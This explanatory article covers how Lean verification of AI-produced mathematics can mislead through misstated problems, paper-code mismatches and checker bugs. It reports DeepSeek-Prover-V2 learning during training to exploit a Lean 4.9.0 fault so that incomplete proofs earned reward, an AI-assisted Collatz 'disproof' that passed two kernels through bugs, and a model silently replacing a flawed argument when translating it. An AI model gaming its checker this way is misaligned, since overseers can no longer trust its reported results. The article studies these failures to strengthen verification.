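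Lean accepted the proofs of both readings, so its acceptance did not show which proof counted as a solution. Erdős died in 1996, so the repaired wording is a reconstruction by people who know his work. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the documentation for the repaired Lean statement, says only that the proof "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended".

### An exponent lost to whole-number division

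A translation into Lean can also misstate a correct source. Terence Tao's *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026) describes an example from a project to formalize results related to the prime number theorem. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translated an inequality containing n^(3/2) using division of natural numbers, which rounds down, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. When n is 100, the intended value is 1,000, but the Lean version gives 100.

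AlphaProof, a Lean prover from Google DeepMind, quickly proved the unintended inequality. Another contributor to the project then pointed out the mistake. Tao replaced the statement, removed the proof and reopened the task. He took most of the blame because he had not reviewed the translation carefully enough; the code had compiled and "looked" right. A person proving the inequality by hand might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy or oddly stated, but an automated prover may not.

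Tao expected the error to be found eventually anyway. The inequality was a step towards a larger theorem, and a later step that needed the bound with n^(3/2) could not have used the one with n. This safeguard works only if the final theorem is stated correctly. An open problem such as 124 is usually the final theorem, so no later step would expose a mistake in its statement.

### Where misstatements come from

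Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library contains 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Its maintainers have corrected 291 misstatements and sorted them by origin.

| Origin | Type | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | The Lean version omits a condition |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | The translator forgets that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
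| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | Brackets are in the wrong place |
| Unstated detail in the source | Implicit convention | 23 | The source means "for large N" but doesn't say so |
| Error in the source | Reporting | 15 | A later paper drops "at most" from the original problem |
| Error in the source | Mathematical | 1 | Problem 728 |

Of the 291 errors, 252 (87%) came from translation and only 16 from the source. The true share of source errors may be higher because they are harder to find. A reviewer can spot a translation error by comparing the code with the text, but finding a source error requires knowledge of the problem's history or of the mathematics.

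### Aletheia and its learned verifier

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest documented test of the other route. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia wrote solutions in ordinary language, and its learned verifier selected the ones that might be correct.

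Experts could not read all 700 solutions, so they read only those that passed. A first group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly reduced these to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely. The table shows the final counts.

| Stage or result | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
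| Ambiguous cases, such as open-ended questions | 12 |
| Solutions with a definite grade | 200 |
| – Wrong argument | 137 |
| – Valid argument about a misread problem | 50 |
| – Valid argument about the intended problem | 13 |

The verifier accepted the 137 wrong arguments, which make up more than two thirds of the graded solutions. As in the earlier calculations, a judge's acceptances are unreliable when correct attempts are rare. Experts did not grade the 488 solutions that failed, so the counts don't show what share of all wrong arguments the verifier accepted or how many good solutions it rejected.

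The 50 solutions to misread problems contain no serious mathematical error, but they answer questions that Erdős did not intend, often trivial ones. Most of the misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning, such as "completeness", which has a strong and a weak form. Bloom's website explains which conventions it uses, but Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia that information. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out.

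Nine of the 13 remaining solutions were already in the literature. In five cases Aletheia had found the published solution, and in four it had apparently rediscovered one. The other four solutions seem to be the first to solve a problem or part of one. That count was once as high as nine but fell as the team and outside experts found earlier work. The experts spent longer searching for earlier solutions and checking the intended meaning of the problems than checking the proofs.

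Even the experts did not always agree on what counts as a proof. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected to a step justified only by "standard comparison theorems", and discussion did not settle the matter. Feng and colleagues used a solution from another run instead. A Lean proof would have avoided this dispute because Lean requires every step to be complete.

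### A misstatement that was not trivial

In most of these cases, an easy proof was the sign that the statement was wrong, but Problem 75 had no such sign. It concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of infinitely many points joined by edges. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to give neighbouring points different colours. The problem asks whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁ (the smallest uncountable infinity) even though every large finite part of it contains a big set of points with no edges between them.

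Aletheia correctly answered yes, using a theorem published in 2020, and the question was not trivial. Feng and colleagues learned that it was not the intended problem only after consulting outside experts. The website had accurately copied flawed wording from a 1995 paper by Erdős, who had stated the problem correctly in two other papers.

Another Google DeepMind model had answered a stronger version of the question, but Feng and colleagues explain that this version omitted the condition that the graph have only ℵ₁ points. The model's construction used more points, so it answered the question as written but not the one Erdős meant. The model's argument also had an invalid step, which the team repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. Lean would have rejected the invalid step but accepted the repaired proof of the flawed version.

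### How much Lean would have helped

If Aletheia had written every solution in Lean, and Lean had checked them all without difficulty, the 137 wrong arguments would have failed and the 63 valid ones would have passed. The share of solutions that correctly solved the intended problem would have risen from 6.5% (13 of 200) to 21% (13 of 63), but the other 50 accepted proofs would still have answered the wrong question.

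Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification can't help with misread problems or missed literature. This is true of the proof check, but formalizing a problem can help with misreadings because someone has to choose a precise meaning for every term before the search for a proof begins. A mathematician can review that choice once, and every system that tries the problem then works on the same version. An expert who knew Bloom's conventions could have prevented many of Aletheia's misreadings this way. The benefit disappears if the system translates the problem itself and nobody checks the translation, because any misreading then goes into the Lean statement.

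A later test of the formal route shows that a shared library of statements doesn't remove the difficulty. AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, tried all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures and settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, went through those nine statements, which belong to seven problems:

- Four problems were unambiguously solved.
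- One depended on the meaning of "density". The system settled two readings, and a third is still open.
- One had three parts, and the system settled two of them.
- For the last, the system settled only a variant.

These figures can't show which system was better, because Aletheia attempted whole problems, while the 353 statements included separate parts and variants of the same problem. The nine statements are only those counted as settled, and the comparison omits how many other proofs merely exposed a faulty statement. But even when Lean had checked the proofs, a person who knew the problems had to work out what had been solved.

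### How FrontierMath Erdős vets its statements

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, built FrontierMath Erdős to measure whether AI systems can solve important open problems. Bloom chose the problems from 652 that were open in August 2026. The benchmark has 68 Lean statements covering 65 problems, and a system has to prove each statement or its negation. Adamczewski and Bloom used different checks for statements from different sources.

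Fifty statements come from Formal Conjectures, where people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. The maintainers also have AlphaProof try to prove and disprove the statements, because a surprisingly easy proof or disproof often reveals a mistake in the statement. When the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that represented it best.

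Problem 128 is an example of a mistake that the library has already corrected. The problem concerns whether a graph must contain a triangle if every induced subgraph on at least half of the vertices has many edges. The website used the word "subgraph" without "induced". A subgraph can leave out any of the graph's edges, even all of them, so no graph could meet the condition and the claim was vacuously true. The Lean version in the benchmark uses "induced subgraph", which keeps every edge between the chosen vertices.

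The library still contains errors. Its maintainers audited a random sample of 100 statements from an early release, none of them open problems, and found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven had small changes in meaning that left them at least as hard to prove as the originals, four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were weaker than intended. This rate may not apply to the benchmark, whose statements are all open problems and come from a later version of the library. Adamczewski and Bloom give no error rate for their own 68.

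An automatic system translated the other 18 statements, and Bloom compared each one with the original problem. Some problems, such as 138 and 208, had no single clear formulation, so he chose the question that best captured their spirit. This was usually the hardest one, so a system is less likely to succeed by proving an easy variant. Bloom knows the history of these problems unusually well, but relying on one reader is risky. He has said that he added problem 124 to his website without seriously trying to solve it.

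Once the statements are fixed, comparator checks that each submitted proof proves exactly the trusted statement. It would not detect a mistake in the statement itself.

The results are a further check on the statements. In the first official runs, each of five models had $300 and 72 hours per statement. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled five in total. It also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the others without settling any. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page.

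If one of those 56 statements had contained a loophole as simple as the one in problem 728, GPT-6 Astra would probably have found it. The failed attempts are much weaker evidence against a misstatement like the one in problem 75, which replaced the intended question with a different, difficult one.

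## OpenAI's 2026 proofs: the written argument and the Lean code

In the Erdős cases, the danger was that a Lean statement could express the wrong problem. Even when the statement is right, the proof Lean checked may differ from the proof people read. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about fluids as both a 166-page paper and Lean code, and three mathematicians soon found places where the two don't match.

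### What the Navier–Stokes theorem says

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for settling whether smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's proof in 88 hours, and another model then formalized it in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that formalizing the paper by hand would have taken roughly 132,800 hours.

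OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the description that accompanies the code, lists two theorems. Both hold for every positive viscosity (the fluid's internal friction):

- In infinite space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts for all time.
- In a space where everything repeats periodically, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time.

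These are alternatives C and D in the Clay Institute's official list of four. Both allow an outside force, so neither settles whether a flow can break down without one. The theorems also don't include the vortex that OpenAI's paper constructs, so Lean would accept a proof that didn't use it.

People still have to confirm that the Lean statements match the official ones. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* documents a separate Lean version of all four alternatives, which they can use for comparison. It also explains choices that are easy to overlook, such as how to define the rate of change at the starting moment, when there is no earlier time.

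### Where the paper and the code differ

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines the steps between the written proof and the Lean code. It starts from the usual process, in which an AI system translates a written proof into Lean code, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem, so the system can succeed by repairing or replacing the written argument.

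In one test, GPT-6 Astra was told to translate a flawed written proof into Lean. The claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, is true, but the proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The model's Lean code used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's acceptance of the code did not confirm the written proof.

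In the Navier–Stokes proof, the first mismatch concerns an equation that sets an unknown function's rate of change in a fixed direction equal to a given function F. The paper's Lemma 8.6 bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Each function here is a sum of waves with frequencies k. If F has r bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency k has size at most about |k|⁻ʳ. Solving the equation can multiply that size by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|ᵐ. The terms to add are therefore about

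|k|^(m + 1 − r).

With r = m + 4 this is |k|⁻³, and with r = m + 5 it is |k|⁻⁴. In two dimensions the sum is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so both choices work and the paper's stronger claim appears to be correct too. F is smooth, so it has as many derivatives as either proof needs.

The second mismatch is larger. After constructing a flow that breaks down, the paper has to rule out a second, well-behaved solution with the same starting flow and force. It takes two solutions, calls the difference between their velocities w, and shows that w is zero. One step bounds the effect of pressure inside a region of size R. The two versions of the bound are:

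| | Bound on the pressure term |
|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)] |

Here B measures the size of w in the region, A measures how quickly w varies there, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on R. The last terms of the two bounds agree, but the rest of the Lean bound also depends on A. Neither bound follows easily from the other.

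The arguments behind them also differ. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead combines a simpler version of that theorem with another standard inequality, which is where A comes from. A likely reason is that Lean requires a formal proof of every result used, while a written proof can cite a book, so a longer argument built on an easier result may take less work in Lean.

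GPT-6 Astra identified each mismatch in about three minutes. The prompts stated that Bastounis and colleagues suspected a mistranslation, which may have biased the model toward finding one, but they then checked the paper and the code by hand. The learned judge found mismatches that Lean could not, because Lean checks only the code. These two examples don't show how common such mismatches are.

### What Lean's acceptance covers

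Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. They argue only that the code can't show the written argument to be correct, and that the argument needs ordinary peer review. They don't claim to have found an error in OpenAI's paper. OpenAI describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper, which is true of the main theorems but not of every lemma.

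Villatoro (2026) calls the mismatches unsurprising in a reply on his science blog (*El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*). He had read the paper twice and found its ideas convincing but its explanations incomplete in places. He concludes that people must validate the code, which has more than 423,500 lines in 817 files, because a conceptual error in any line would invalidate the proof.

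This is far more checking than the theorem needs. If an intermediate lemma in the code differs from what its author intended, later steps can still use only what the lemma proves. Tao made the same point about the lost exponent in his project. Lean has checked that the steps lead to the final theorem, so people need to read only the statement of that theorem and the definitions it depends on.

Mathematicians also read the paper to understand why the theorem is true and to reuse the method, so an unchecked error in the prose could mislead them. Bastounis and colleagues add that future AI models will learn from such papers. If a developer labelled the paper's steps "correct" because the Lean proof passed, some of those steps would be ones that Lean never checked. LeanPRM reduces this risk by pairing each sentence with its own code, though its audit showed that some risk remains.

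### A limit on faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a textbook starts with a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) with whole-number coefficients. It defines a as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ, sets r = 1/(a + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

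The identity is elementary, but r may not exist:

- If p = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − n, then n = 0 has a solution and n = 1 has none. So a = 1 and r = 1/2.
- If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, then every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. There is no such a, and the textbook's claim refers to nothing.

Lean can accept a translation of the second case anyway. Its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so the code gives a = 0 and r = 1, and the identity holds. Bastounis and colleagues call this a mistranslation and require a faithful translator to refuse the case, so the translator must determine whether a exists.

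The arithmetical hierarchy ranks such questions by difficulty, based on how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate before reaching something a program can check.

| Level | Form of the question | Example about a computer program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there an n that passes the check? | Does it ever stop on this input? |
| 2 | Is there an n for which every x passes? | Is there an input on which it runs forever? |
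| 3 | Is there an n for which every x has a y that passes? | Does it stop on every input beyond some point? |

The level 1 example is the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve it in every case. Each level contains questions that no program could solve even if it were given correct answers to any question from the level below.

Whether a exists is a level 2 question, because it asks if there is an n for which every choice of x₁, …, xₖ fails to solve p = 0. Bastounis and colleagues prove that with nine or more x's, this question is as hard as any at level 2. They also build a version of it at every higher level by adding more alternations to the definition of a. A translator that always responded correctly, with either a faithful translation or a refusal, would need to solve a problem harder than those at any fixed level.

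This result concerns the worst case. Deciding whether an arbitrary statement about whole numbers is true is also impossible in general, yet mathematicians settle many such statements. The theorem doesn't estimate how often translators fail on ordinary papers, and it doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, where nothing in the procedure required the code to follow the prose. A translator could also write "if a exists, then …", which departs slightly from the textbook but leaves open whether a exists and makes the hidden assumption explicit.

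In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote replies from the Lean community's forum. One reader examined a book in which Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements, and could not find a translated statement without a fatal error. Another found that the results proved from an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib. These are individual readers' assessments of two books, but they are reason for caution about learned judges, because Meta relied mainly on AI to check that the translations were faithful.

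### The 722 papers of October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, with "OpenAI" as the only author. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers address 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the model attempted. OpenAI said that it had fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the statements in the Lean code matched those in the papers.

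Kevin Buzzard examined the release in November on his blog, Xena. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. He counted 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in itself, but it isn't the conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician replying to the post, believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

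These are gaps in coverage, not mistranslations. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published some formalizations before finishing them. Readers may see "Lean code" beside a paper and assume that Lean has checked its main result.

OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formalization catches such mistakes. About 55% of the papers had no code, so three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). If all three shared the same error, the evidence would be even weaker.

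### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before believing that Lean has checked a theorem, especially if AI wrote the code. His misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, with its conditions in a different order here, shows why each one is needed:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The Lean statement `FermatsLastTheorem` doesn't match the informal one, because it lets a, b and c be 0. Requiring a and b to be at least 1 would fix it. Someone who knows Lean can spot the mismatch at a glance by reading the statement, but not from its name alone.

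**2. Does the code compile?** This code compiles, because a false statement can still be meaningful. Compiling a large project can take substantial computing resources. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of the real Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled.

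**3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?** The code above only names a statement and doesn't prove it. A theorem with the placeholder `sorry` as its proof would also compile, with a warning. A file can also change the meaning of a symbol so that a theorem looks right but means something else. Comparator guards against all of these, but it doesn't check whether the trusted statement is the paper's main theorem. For paper 194, OpenAI's statement is in a folder of comparator files, and comparator would accept a proof of Corollary 5.4.

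**4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?** Buzzard's Fermat statement is false, so a working kernel can't accept a proof of it from the standard axioms. If a proof of a false statement passed the first three checks, the kernel would be at fault. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a kernel bug let Lean accept a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. Running several independently written kernels reduces this risk.

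Buzzard notes that for many of OpenAI's papers, nobody has yet answered all four questions, although he has no reason to expect failures. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the same questions to 26 short Lean files behind a website that an AI model writes, and its results suggest where faults are most likely.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the statements match? | 13 descriptions on the site claimed more than the files proved |
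| Does the code compile? | 24 of the 26 files did in the newest version of Lean |
| Does it prove what the site says, from the stated axioms? | No use of `sorry` or added axioms, but eight theorems used a standard axiom that their pages had ruled out |
| Do other kernels agree? | Six kernels accepted all 26 files after repairs |

Programs could answer the last three questions. AI agents addressed the first by comparing each description with the code, and they reported 20 more possible mismatches that the site had not yet fixed. The agents may have missed others.

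### When the statement itself is long

The difficulty of the first question depends on which definitions Mathlib already has. Buzzard's clearest example of a hard case is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Around 5,600 of those lines hold definitions that a reader would need to check, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, most of which Mathlib still lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully.

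He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, he reasons, the real one would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and impossible to prove. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to include extra groups, which would make the theorem easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

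Buzzard and six other Lean experts warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that formalizing mathematics badly is likely to do lasting damage. A faulty definition in a shared library would change the meaning of every theorem that relies on it, without causing an error in Lean.

The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to check in this respect. It says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib already had definitions of the function and the hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof has more than 17 million lines of Lean, far more than the Navier–Stokes proof, but nobody has to read them to know what it proves. According to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s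 Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026), two tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's definition, and several checkers accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it.

Alpöge published the argument only in Lean, with no paper to compare with the code or to explain it. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said he did not yet understand the proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), written a week before the announcement, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument and convinced himself.

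## Proofs that Lean accepted because of software faults

Confidence in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on the programs that checked it. Bugs in such programs have let invalid proofs through in two well-documented cases. In 2025, a fault in Lean's front end, which reads code and reports errors, hid gaps in proofs by a DeepSeek model. In 2026, a fault in Lean's kernel led it to accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

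### A fault that looked like a skill

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, to write Lean proofs. During reinforcement learning, a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise.

The smaller model did surprisingly well on PutnamBench, a set of Putnam competition problems stated in Lean. It solved 13 problems that the larger model had not, raising their combined total from 49 to 62 out of 658. Many of its proofs handled the sizes of finite sets in an unusual way, and Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

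Another of their results now looks like a warning sign. The models could write a proof directly or reason in words first, and the table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Proof written directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| ProofNet | 1,024 | 24.7% | 29.6% |
| PutnamBench | 1,024 | 23 of 658 | 11 of 658 |

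Reasoning first helped on the other two benchmarks but halved the score on PutnamBench.

Jiang (2025) started a thread about the release of *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on the Lean community's forum on 30 April. The next day, a reader pointed out that the two PutnamBench proofs printed in the paper, which had passed the automatic check, seemed to prove nothing of substance. Another noticed that one of them ignored most of the problem's assumptions. Others then ran the proofs and found them incomplete.

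Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, traces the problem to a fault in Lean 4.9.0. One of Lean's tactics searches the library for a theorem that would finish the proof. If it finds none, it leaves a `sorry`, and Lean normally prints a warning. Under certain conditions, version 4.9.0 printed no warning, left the theorem being proved out of its record of proved results, and never sent the proof to the kernel. A program that looked only for errors and warnings would therefore count the proof as complete. Newer versions of Lean already had a fix.

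The forum's users disagreed about what to call the bug. Patrick Massot, a mathematician in the discussion, objected to the term "soundness bug", which means a bug that lets the kernel accept an invalid proof. Here the proofs had never reached the kernel. He thought the main fault was in DeepSeek's checking process, which didn't confirm that the kernel had accepted them.

A proof with a hidden gap earns the same reward as a real proof. Ren and colleagues sampled 32 attempts at each theorem. If one attempt passes only because of the fault and the other 31 fail, its advantage is √31, or about +5.6, the same as for a single genuine proof. Training starts to reinforce the trick after the model has found it by chance only a few times.

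DeepSeek later disclosed the problem in its technical report. According to Vamshi and Yang's summary of the report, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes exploited the fault in Lean 4.9.0 on PutnamBench. The larger model's PutnamBench result also seems to have changed from 49 problems to 47, the figure given in *Goedel-Prover-V2*. The effect on miniF2F was small. Forum users found one affected proof among the published solutions, for a validation-set problem that didn't count towards the main test score.

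### What an axiom audit removed

In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang checked whether the same model still produced such proofs. They ran it on 659 PutnamBench problems, both by plain sampling and with their tree search. They then used Lean to list the axioms behind every proof that had compiled and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`, which marks a missing step. If a proof also contained the suspicious construction that DeepSeek had described, they deleted it and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

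| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Removed | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The invalid proofs would have distorted the conclusions as well as the totals. Raising sampled attempts from 32 to 128 appeared to solve five more problems before the audit, but only one more after it. The apparent advantage of tree search at 128 attempts also fell from 26 problems to 15.

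Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model already tended to produce invalid proofs, and that search may have increased their number without causing the tendency. The results at 128 attempts fit this explanation, since the audit removed 44% of the solutions from sampling and 43% of those from search. At 32 attempts it removed 31% and 41%, but these counts are small and come from single runs.

The audit found no such proofs from the other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover, on any of four benchmarks. DeepSeek's model produced them only on PutnamBench.

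Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, not the faulty 4.9.0. In this version, the invalid theorems did enter Lean's record, with `sorryAx` among their axioms, but the usual scan for `sorry` still missed them. It is unclear why the scan missed them. In May 2025, a forum user had reported that Kimina Lean Server, the checking server involved, correctly marked one of DeepSeek's published proofs as incomplete. Fixing Lean did not remove the behavior the model had learned in training.

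### The Collatz "disproof"

DeepSeek's invalid proofs had slipped past the kernel without a check. In July 2026, the kernel checked an invalid proof and accepted it.

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

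De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes how the bug came to light:

- On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI help. It contained no `sorry`.
- On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day in version 4.32.2.

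`False` is a statement that has no valid proof. Anyone who can prove it can prove any statement and its negation. Gopinathan's version therefore showed that the "disproof" did not depend on the Collatz procedure.

The bug was in the kernel's support for nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data defined by listing the ways to build it. It is nested if its definition uses it inside another type. For example, a family tree can consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. This translation could drop parts of the original, so the kernel never checked them and could miss an invalid expression there. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic.

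Lean's front end would have caught the invalid expression, but a Lean file can contain programs that pass definitions directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting these programs. De Moura disagrees, because an attacker could also get around the front end by writing Lean's compiled files or modifying its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

### Why a second kernel also accepted it

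Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug in how it checked expressions that extract one component of a larger object. The proof passed both kernels because the part that Lean's kernel skipped contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report, so only an outdated version accepted the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested another explanation, that AI models strong enough to find both bugs had recently become available.

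A second kernel protects less against an AI system that is looking for a way past both kernels than against random errors. An invalid proof would almost never trigger a bug in both kernels by chance, but an AI system can deliberately combine a bug from each.

Kernels can also share a bug when they aren't written independently. A third kernel, lean4lean, contained the same bug as the official one because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. Its developer, Mario Carneiro, is working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, and de Moura expects that this work would have exposed the bug.

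### How much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, used the case on his blog, Machine Logic, to argue that Lean's kernel contains too much. Proof assistants based on set theory or simple type theory can construct inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't create a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, so a mistake in their implementation can make every statement provable.

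Paulson also doubts the value of second kernels. Lean stores a full record of each proof so that other programs can recheck it, which he compares to towing a spare car everywhere. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. In the Collatz case, the second checker also failed to catch the error.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. According to de Moura's postmortem of 1 August, nanoda caught all the ones he had found by then. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.1, from 21 August, describe bugs that OpenAI's models found later. Nanoda caught both exploits based on one bug but accepted a bogus proof based on another. A second kernel can therefore block many invalid proofs. These tests don't settle Paulson's doubt about whether independent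 checkers catch errors in ordinary use, because people and AI systems were deliberately looking for bugs.

Some work on Lean now follows the approach Paulson recommends. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a tool that rebuilds any inductive type in Lean from five basic types and proves that the result obeys the right rules. The tool also caught the two exploits that nanoda caught. Paulson doesn't claim that a small kernel prevents all errors, and he notes that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

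### Four defences

The table shows four ways developers can check a Lean proof and how each would have handled the two cases. Each row adds to the checks above it.

| Check | Gaps hidden by Lean 4.9.0 | Collatz "disproof" |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for `sorry` | Missed | Missed |
| Axiom audit | Caught | Missed |
| Recheck against a fixed statement in a separate process | Caught | Missed |
| Outdated nanoda | Caught | Missed |
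| Current nanoda | Caught | Caught |

Searching the code for the keyword `sorry`, or looking for Lean's warning about it, quickly finds gaps that are openly marked. But a tactic can insert a `sorry` that isn't in the text, and the warning can fail to appear.

**Auditing axioms** would have exposed DeepSeek's proofs, as Rute explains. Lean 4.9.0 had never recorded the theorems, so a request for their axioms would have returned an error that they didn't exist. The audit command can have bugs too. While investigating DeepSeek's proofs, forum users found that a pre-release version of Lean 4.19 listed no axioms for a theorem whose proof was a `sorry`. An axiom audit also can't reveal a kernel bug like the one behind the Collatz proof, because the kernel accepts the invalid step without an extra axiom.

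The tool comparator **rechecks proofs against a fixed statement** in a separate process. The fixed statement matters because a tool that rechecks only the theorems it receives may not detect that one is missing. Rute notes that such a tool alone would not have caught DeepSeek's invalid proof, because Lean 4.9.0 never exported the theorem.

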